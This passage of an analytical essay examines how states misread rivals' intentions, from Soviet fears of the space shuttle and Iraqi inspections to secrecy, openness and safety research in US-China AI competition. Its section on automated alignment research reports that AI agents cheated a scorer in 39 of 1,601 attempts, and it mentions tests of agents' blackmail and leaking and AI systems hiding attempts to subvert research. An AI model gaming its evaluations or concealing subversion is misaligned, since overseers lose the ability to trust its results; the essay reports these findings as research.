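They found that the shuttle could land about 2,000 kilometers to the side of its flight path, compared with 200 to 500 for a capsule. The Pentagon had demanded this ability. A craft with that range could take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, circle the Earth once and land where it had started. It could also bring back 14.5 tons, exactly the weight it could carry from Vandenberg into a near-polar orbit. They thought this could hardly be a coincidence.

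They reckoned that any such flight would cross Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on its first orbit. It would come from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north. They therefore suggested that the shuttle could dive into the atmosphere and release a nuclear bomb, which would hit Moscow three or four minutes later. The shuttle would then fire its engines, climb out of the atmosphere and return to California.

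The study did not address an elementary flaw in the plan. The shuttle's cargo doors were on top, and the crew could not open them during reentry. The mathematicians also had evidence of a civilian purpose. European companies were already building a science laboratory to fly in the cargo bay, and the study acknowledged its scientific value. But the study described the civilian missions as "good cover" for the military ones.

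By Bayes' rule, if science missions make it more likely that the shuttle is a bomber, their absence must make it less likely. An analyst who would have found a shuttle with no science missions more suspicious therefore cannot count the missions as evidence against the Americans.

The mathematicians were right that the shuttle would not save money, but they wrongly assumed that the Americans knew this too and had to be hiding the real purpose. The Space Review judged that the Americans were lying to themselves. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that the shuttle is a weapon, and is certain that a weapon would look uneconomic. If he thinks an honest civilian program would look that uneconomic only 5 percent of the time, his belief rises to 90 percent. If he raises that 5 percent to 50 because governments often misjudge costs, his belief rises only to 46 percent. A foreign analyst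 who decides that American AI companies can never earn back what they spend could likewise infer a hidden purpose, when the companies may simply be too optimistic.

Contrary to popular accounts, The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* shows that the study did not persuade the Soviet leadership to build its own shuttle, Buran. The government approved Buran on February 17, 1976, nine days before the first version of the study went to print. But the decree approving it confirms that the leadership already had similar suspicions. Its first listed objective was to counteract a likely adversary's efforts to expand the military use of space.

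Other Soviet experts suspected other weapons. Researchers at TsNIIMash, the country's leading space research institute, noted that the United States had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and now planned to launch 1,770 tons and bring back 820. They concluded that the shuttle would carry experimental laser and particle-beam weapons into space and return them for adjustment. A Smithsonian curator told National Geographic that the Soviets speculated the shuttle would capture or destroy satellites. The experts agreed that the shuttle had a hostile purpose but disagreed about the weapon, which suggests that suspicion was guiding their reading of the evidence.

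But Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who led the design of Buran's airframe and had earlier worked on a small spaceplane, called the bomber study "nonsense". He may have understood the shuttle's real abilities better than anyone else in the Soviet program.

The misreading mostly cost the Soviet Union money. Buran absorbed a large part of the space budget for about a decade and made one short uncrewed flight, in 1988, before its cancellation in 1992. The consequences could have been worse, because after hearing the study's conclusions, the institute's director, Mstislav Keldysh, reportedly suggested declaring any shuttle flight over Soviet territory an act of aggression and responding with Soviet forces. On the American side, William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, warned in 1978 that shuttle launches from Florida toward the Soviet Union would resemble missile launches, and that if a shuttle broke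 up on the way, "a severe Soviet response cannot be discounted".

The case is an imperfect test of how states interpret ambiguous technology. The Pentagon did plan to launch military satellites on the shuttle, so the Soviets were right that it had a military use, though wrong about its main purpose. Much of the story also comes from memoirs, and historians do not know what Soviet intelligence told the leadership. But the mathematicians' reasoning survives in writing, and it shows that they gave too little weight to innocent explanations, the same error that raises 31 percent to 68 percent.

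### What American and Chinese officials say about each other

In 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the talks took place, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

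Their suspicion is reasonable up to a point, because a leading country that wants dominance could gain from a freeze that preserves its lead. Suppose a leading state would propose limits 60 percent of the time if it sought dominance and 70 percent of the time if it sought security. A Chinese observer who initially saw a 30 percent chance that the United States sought dominance should then lower that estimate to about 27 percent after an American proposal. On these figures, the proposal offers little reassurance, but it isn't evidence of a trap. Beijing also accepted at least one limit in November 2024, when it agreed with Washington to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

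American observers are suspicious too. Chinese officials and companies emphasize using AI across the economy, and most insiders take this at face value, according to the newspaper. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said many people in the American AI community cannot believe China isn't focused on AGI. They wonder whether the talk of applications is "a fake out" for a program hidden in the mountains. If Sheehan is right, they are treating civilian work much as the Soviet mathematicians treated the shuttle's science missions.

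Two former officials of the Biden administration disagree about China's aims. Sullivan thinks China is less preoccupied with AGI than the United States is. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims of disinterest and says it did not choose to fall behind. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain openly about a lack of compute. If Remler is right, China is moving more slowly because it can't go faster, not because it is holding back, so its pace is poor evidence of peaceful aims.

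Officials can also attribute the conduct of companies to the state behind them. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means reproducing their performance at a fraction of the cost, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. By September the United States was accusing China itself of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026). China replied that the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

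That month David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, said that China had already rejected a slowdown. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he added. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, singled out the models of Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that others could use AI to threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. Such statements are weak evidence of what either government privately believes, since officials also use them to win support for their policies. Others in China were more conciliatory, including Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, who called for more dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

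In an essay of September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for keeping the restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to the Associated Press. A Chinese official who already believes that the United States seeks dominance can read the chip restrictions as its real aim and the call for cooperation as cover, while one who believes that Americans are frightened can read both as precautions.

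## Whether secrecy is evidence of hostile intent

AI companies keep secret much of what a rival government would like to know. A Chinese analyst could interpret Anthropic's redactions to METR's report as ordinary commercial caution or as a sign that the United States has something to hide. As with acceleration, secrecy is evidence of hostile aims only to the extent that peaceful programs are more open than hostile ones.

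### Why a program may hide its pace

A laboratory that finds a way to halve its training costs may keep the method secret so that competitors cannot copy it. It may also hide which model is best and where it runs, so that thieves do not know what to steal. If Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival might risk a limited attack on data centers to prevent a decisive lead, even a state with no hostile plans is safer if it hides its lead. A laboratory that learns how its model could help someone make a pathogen should not publish the details. And a state preparing a bid for dominance would hide its progress so that rivals did not react in time.

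A state may also hide its pace because it is slow. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites earlier models in which states that others consider weak tend to arm in secret, because they expect better negotiating terms if nobody can measure their strength.

Secrecy is weak evidence of hostile intent because states have many innocent motives for it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival seeks dominance. If every dominance-seeking state hides how fast its program is advancing, and 90 percent of security-seeking states do too, secrecy should raise that estimate only to 32 percent.

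A change from openness to silence may be more informative. American physicists published major findings on nuclear fission until about 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable and they started to conceal their results. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap in the journals and warned Stalin in 1942 that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He inferred the program correctly, but the missing papers were poor evidence of American intentions toward the Soviet Union, because the Americans had begun the program out of fear of Germany.

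### When silence looks guilty

Under one argument from the economics of disclosure, silence is close to a confession. The owner of an excellent used car will show buyers a mechanic's report. Buyers then assume that a seller without a report has a worse car, so the owner of the next-best car has a reason to produce one too. This continues until only the owner of the worst car shows no report. Economists call this process unraveling.

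Suppose three states have AI programs that look the same from abroad. The programs' true threat levels are 0, 5 and 10, each level is equally likely for any given program, and each state wants its rival to rate its program as low as possible. If no state discloses anything, the rival rates each program at the average, 5. If disclosure has no downside, the state with the harmless program proves that its level is 0. The average for the other two rises to 7.5, so the state with the middle program proves that its level is 5, and the rival correctly rates the remaining program at 10.

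Now suppose disclosure costs 3, in lost secrets or new vulnerabilities. The harmless program still discloses, but the process stops there:

| True threat level | Rating plus cost if it discloses | Rating if it stays silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7.5 | Disclose |
| 5 | 8 | 7.5 | Stay silent |
| 10 | 13 | 7.5 | Stay silent |

The rival overestimates the middle program by 2.5 and underestimates the dangerous one by the same amount.

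The result also depends on what states expect their rival to believe. If the rival rates every silent program at 10, the state with the middle program does better to disclose, because 8 is less than 10, and the rival's assumption turns out to be correct. But if the harm from disclosure exceeds 5, that state still stays silent, and the rival overestimates its program by 5.

Disclosing information about an AI program may do a state serious harm, and the harm is hard to predict. Daley points out that a series of routine reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. Talks can reveal information too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026 that former American officials valued AI safety talks for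 their insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials therefore have a good reason to say little at such talks.

Unraveling also requires that the innocent can prove their innocence. A mechanic can confirm that a car is sound, but a foreign government could read all of a laboratory's records and still be unsure what the research was for.

### Why states refuse inspections

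In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) base their theory on the harm that disclosure can do to a state. States spent about 2.2 percent of the world's economic output on their armed forces in 2016, and many would be better off if they agreed to spend less. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in to show that it is complying. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating.

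In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches and can respond by attacking or arming. A deal has to be transparent enough that the first state would not gain by cheating. It also has to be secure, meaning that inspections do not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose a secret weapons program has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, costs 1, and would be worth 30 if it succeeded. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5. Keeping the deal is worth 10, which the cheater loses if the program succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the other side detects it first. Leaving aside the discount for future gains, cheating does not pay when:

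10 × [0.2 + 0.8*t*] ≥ 5

The chance of detecting a program that has not yet succeeded, *t*, must be at least 37.5 percent. If spies and satellites give only a 20 percent chance, the state has to admit inspectors. But if any access that raises *t* above 30 percent would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the deal fails even though both states would have gained from it.

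In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only the weapons being inspected, however great the temptation to cheat. Under this theory, a state that refuses inspectors may be protecting something unrelated to those weapons.

British conduct between the world wars fits the theory well. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly to hide how poorly prepared it was. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British officials were especially worried that France, a friendly country, would find out and stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

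In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 only after narrowing the inspections to reveal less.

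Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics than Coe and Vaynman, who reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would be too dangerous to accept. This may understate the role of politics, since hawks can also demand more inspection than a deal needs. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in the book that the uncertainty created by a change of leadership or social unrest can make agreements possible.

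### Iraq before 2003

The American misreading of Iraq shows how much harm a wrong inference from secrecy can do. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs and admit United Nations inspectors. It had suspended the programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors, so senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

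Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programs and ran his bodyguard. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

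American suspicion had some basis. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons program for years, and inspectors learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002, American intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence of continuing programs, but they had not expected to find much because Iraq was good at concealment. An analyst who reasons this way will not become less suspicious when inspectors find nothing. A few analysts suggested that Iraq might be secretive to protect the regime, but senior officials did not adopt that view.

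Postwar investigators thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation for Iraq's secrecy, but either way, Iraq was not hiding an arsenal.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Inspectors who could go anywhere would eventually have found out whether Iraq had the weapons, whereas the American and Chinese AI programs certainly exist and only their purpose is in doubt. Iraq's refusals to admit inspectors also broke an obligation it had after losing a war, while an AI company that keeps its methods secret usually breaks none. Finally, the United States could invade Iraq without risking nuclear retaliation. A similar mistake about China would more likely lead to a faster race or covert sabotage than to an invasion.

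### What states choose to reveal

A state cannot deter rivals with a weapon they don't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying life on Earth, but does not announce it in time to deter one. But a rival that learns of a capability may find a way to counter it.

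Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, qualified this view for long peacetime rivalries. They found that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, presumably because they then lose less by exposing it, and if they doubt that the rival can counter it.

These conditions suggest what states will hide about their AI programs. A state has reason to hide a flaw that a rival has missed in its own software, because the rival could repair it, and a better training method, because a rival could copy it. A huge computing cluster is worth showing off, because a rival may need years to match it. These incentives are much the same whether a state seeks security or dominance, so when it publicizes its chips and hides its methods, an observer can infer little about its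 aims.

Disclosure is not always a sign of good faith either. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes how a state can reveal just enough about a new capability to make its rivals waste money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand.

### When knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

So far, the case for openness has rested on preventing mistakes about intentions. But if two states know exactly how close they are, they may both take greater risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled two states that race to build a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that it will avoid disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its performance, *k*, is *x* − *s*. The first state's chance of winning is:

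e^(*mk*₁) ÷ [e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 55 percent when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. Learning the rival's position can raise or lower the danger, since states compete less when they discover they are far apart but sacrifice safety when they discover they are close.

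The effect of closeness is greatest when the better performer always wins. The leader's level of safety then equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, a measure of how much a state loses when its rival succeeds. If enmity is 0.9, a leader accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster when its lead is 0.45 and a 90 percent risk when its lead is 0.09. For one set of values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The race is always at least as safe when states do not know even their own capability as when each knows only its own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead is reluctant to gamble.

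They illustrate the model with Cold War races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles but did not prove it. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. The Sputnik launch of October 1957, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space. The United States, which had not hurried its own satellite, launched one within four months. South Africa avoided a race by hiding its nuclear program. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, but its rivals did not know how far it had come.

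The examples support the model only loosely, because they mostly show how fast states built weapons, not how much safety they gave up. The missile case also fits poorly, because the United States raced even though it believed it was far behind. In the model, knowing that it is far behind should discourage a state from racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of proof. The model also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so secrecy could make accidents less likely and still make war more likely.

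The gap between the United States and China may be uncomfortably small. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September 2026 summit that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Knowing the gap precisely could make both countries less careful if small leads in AI decide the outcome, but it should help if luck still matters a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be decisive when people can forecast progress confidently, but nobody has measured how decisive they are in AI.

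### Closed American models

Most leading American models are closed, meaning customers can use them but cannot download them or examine the numbers inside. In September 2026 Liu Chong, a researcher at a Chinese institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security, wrote that this was causing growing concern abroad. Choi (2026) recounts in the Korean report *China Proposes a Common Language of Risk to the US* that Liu wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about AI risks.

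Liu wanted the two countries to agree on which kinds of autonomous behavior are dangerous, what counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He said they did not need to share core technology or model weights. A company could help answer these questions without revealing how it trains its models.

Other Chinese critics see closed models as a sign of American aims. In the interview *Say No to America's "AI Bullying"* (2026), the commentator Gao Zhikai said the United States was using them to monopolize the benefits of AI and dominate others. He also cited an agreement giving eight American AI companies access to secret military documents as proof that Washington wanted to turn AI into a weapon. According to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, more mildly urged Americans not to draw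 an "iron curtain" around AI and to treat it as a field for cooperation.

The agreement Gao mentioned is evidence of military use, but closed models are weak evidence of a wish to dominate, because a company that sells access has a commercial reason not to give its product away. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their models in China. This makes the models harder for Chinese customers to judge, but a security-seeking government that feared theft might want the same restrictions.

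American officials also complain about what they cannot see. Sacks, for example, claims that nobody could verify a Chinese promise to slow down. China's own regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. The United States has no such rule either, although Amodei has proposed outside evaluators.

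### Whether open models reassure

Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so anyone can download and test them. Some also speak openly about their ambitions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This is some evidence that China is not hiding all its advanced research, but it does not rule out a secret program alongside the public one.

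A released model shows what that model can do, but not what the laboratory has built since, how fast its research is moving or what the armed forces are doing with the results. Open releases would also understate a program most when it was accelerating. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch index, and it releases each one six months after finishing it. Outsiders then see a program 7.5 points behind the real one. If automated research doubles the pace, the same delay widens the gap to 15 points.

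Releasing models can also be a way to compete. A company that is behind can win users this way without giving up a lead. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, now build on Chinese ones. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent evidently sees openness as competition, since he said in September 2026 that the United States needed more open models to counter China.

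The American reaction suggests that open release has not been very reassuring. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes American political and technology circles as close to panic over Chinese models, and says the Trump administration reportedly considered banning them. A Chinese news site may exaggerate American fear, but the reaction is what Emery-Xu and colleagues would predict when a public demonstration shows that a rival is close.

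A leading state that promptly released its best models would be more reassuring, because it would be giving up part of its lead, whatever its intentions. The reassurance would be incomplete, since the state with the most chips could still run the most copies and train the next model first. The release would also be hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

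China's openness may not last either. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's policy. Based on its conduct during COVID-19, she expects it to become more secretive rather than share what happened. American analysts would then see Chinese releases stop, which might also happen at the start of a bid for dominance.

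## Safety research that looks like capability research

A government might try to reassure a rival by pointing to its safety research, meaning work intended to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or goals that nobody gave them. The rival could doubt this reassurance for three reasons. Some safety work also makes models more useful. Automated safety research relies on the same AI systems and chips as automated capability research. And a state can use a powerful system against others only if the system reliably obeys, so even sincere work on control may look threatening.

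### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that made models more useful. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first to give answers the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly because nobody can write down a precise rule for what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

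*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique that also improves performance. The overlap is hard to avoid. If raters mark down wrong answers as well as rude ones, the training also rewards accuracy.

### What safety tests measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap. They took 26 chat models and combined each model's scores on 12 benchmarks (standardized tests) of general capability into one number, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. Then they compared the models' ranking on that number with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models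 tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) | −31% |
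| Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5 percent with each other. That comparison is a little unfair, because a combined score contains less noise than a single test, but it still suggests that some safety benchmarks were in effect measuring capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of them were. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

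Whether a measure of calibration also tracks capability can depend on the formula used. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. But on the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, the first gets 0.24 and the second 0.09, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 95.5 percent for the Brier score and 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration alone.

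Later studies have mostly supported the idea that some safety tests largely measure general capability and others don't. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior tracked capability more closely than they tracked rankings on other tests with the same label. For instance, a widely reported test of social bias behaved more like a reasoning test. But models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to refuse harmless requests too, which reflects a trade-off rather than general ability.

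Tests of how models behave, rather than what they know, seem the most distinct from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between general ability and reluctance to use dangerous capabilities. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Scores on two knowledge tests had a 60 percent correlation with success at ordinary tasks, but a −44 percent correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −16 percent when more models were added, so the direction of that relationship is uncertain.

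None of these studies measured whether safety researchers make models more capable. A high correlation means that more capable models do better on a safety test, which could be true even if the researchers' work added nothing to capability. The evidence that it does add something comes from cases such as human feedback. The correlations do show that a rival cannot take a rising safety score as proof that a laboratory has worked on safety, because a larger training run may raise the same score.

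### Safety research by AI systems

Automation makes the two kinds of research look even more alike, because copies of the same models now do the work in both. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read each other's findings and build on them.

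Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used a geometric mean, which is zero if the share on any benchmark is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 33 percent an ordinary average would give. They also rejected any method that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

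For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, since the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

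In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the model's behavior. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent.

Very little in this arrangement is specific to safety. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of hacking skill, the same agents, using the same chips and shared leaderboard, would probably search for ways to improve that skill. An outsider who saw only the activity in the data center could not tell which tests the agents were using.

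The experiment is weaker evidence that safety research needs a large share of a laboratory's compute. At half an hour each, 1,601 training runs take about 800 chip-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips supplies in about five minutes. This excludes the chips that ran the agents and scored the results, but the total was probably still small compared with a frontier training run. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and studying those would take many long runs. A state could then have an honest reason to use a huge cluster for safety research, and a state using its cluster for something else could falsely give the same reason.

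The agents also succeeded at the part of safety research that is easiest to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much of the rest is hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) adds that automation may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. Suppose a laboratory divides its effort equally between the two, and automation makes its capability research four times as productive but its safety research only twice as productive. The laboratory then produces twice as much capability research as safety research, although its priorities have not changed.

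### Control makes power usable

A dominance bid is an attempt to turn a lead in AI into lasting power over rivals. A state would be reckless to try one if it could not trust its most powerful system to follow orders. Research that makes the system obedient removes that obstacle, even if the researchers only want to prevent accidents.

Safety research can also make restraint harder to achieve. If it cut the risk that racing leads to disaster from 40 percent to 10 percent, then by Katzke and Futerman's arithmetic a government would need to be 90 percent confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 60 percent, before holding back itself.

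The same plan can contain both safety measures and preparations to use an advantage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could run such a project safely. It proposes emergency pauses, independent audits and a board with the power to block the training of new models. It also proposes a detailed plan for using a decisive advantage over adversaries without violence and without taking away their sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. A Chinese analyst might pay more attention to the plan for using an advantage than to these qualifications. Still, the proposal comes from one researcher, so it is poor evidence of the US government's intentions.

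A rival also has reason to welcome safety work, because an uncontrolled American system could harm China too. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 percent chance that an American system will harm them by accident and a 5 percent chance that the United States will use it against them. Better control cuts the risk of an accident to 5 percent but raises the risk of deliberate use to 15 percent. If the two dangers are separate and equally bad, China's total risk falls from 25 percent to 20 percent. But if the risk of deliberate use rises to 30 percent instead, the total rises to 35 percent. Whether safety research reassures a rival therefore depends largely on what the rival already believes about the other state's aims.

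Heavy investment in controlling AI systems is weak evidence that a state seeks dominance, since security-seeking states also want systems that obey. If 90 percent of dominance-seeking states and 80 percent of security-seeking ones make this investment, an observer who starts with a 30 percent belief that a state seeks dominance should raise it to only about 33 percent on seeing the investment.

### Which safety work an outsider could recognize

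Some kinds of safety work are easier to recognize than others. Nobody appears to have tested how foreign analysts interpret them, so the order below is based on what each kind produces and who else could use it.

| Rank | Kind of work | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident reports | They describe failures, do little to improve a model and can embarrass the publisher. |
| 2 | Dangerous-capability tests | Testing a model does not strengthen it, but a weapons program needs the same measurements. |
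| 3 | Interpretability | Studying how a model works inside can expose deception or show how to make the model better. |
| 4 | Alignment training | It changes the model itself, often making it both safer and more useful. |
| 5 | Protection of model weights | It shuts out thieves and foreign observers alike, and a state planning a dominance bid needs it too. |

Incident reports come first only if they are reasonably complete. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies record every attempt by an AI system to subvert their research, along with its severity and how they detected it. They warn that the records could reveal specific vulnerabilities, and that the count may be too low if AI systems hide what they do. A company might therefore publish totals without details, so that a rival would learn much less.

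Dangerous-capability tests are almost as easy to mistake for capability research. The biological weapons benchmark in Ren and colleagues' study gives a higher safety score to a model that knows less, so a weapons developer could use the same questions to look for a model that knows more. The purpose is clearer when the tester commits in advance to restrict any model whose dangerous capabilities exceed a certain level.

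Interpretability falls between safety and capability research because its results could serve either. A researcher who finds the part of a model that produces false statements might use that discovery to catch lies or to raise accuracy. Ren and colleagues left this field out because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their study does not show which use is more common.

Alignment training ranks lower because an outsider cannot tell gains in safety from gains in usefulness, as the history of training models on human feedback suggests.

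When a state protects model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, an observer cannot tell whether it is keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists or preserving a lead over its rival. According to RAND research cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Good protection could therefore bring intelligence agencies into a commercial data center, which would look to foreign observers like a military takeover.

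### The Soviet biological program

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets states keep dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines, but bans types and quantities that have no such justification. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded a secret weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that also produced vaccines and medicines. The Soviet Union also had a real defensive program, code-named Problem 5, which officials used as cover for offensive research.

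In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Much of the best evidence eventually came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organization's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. Alibek said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in a wartime mobilization, far more than any vaccine program needs.

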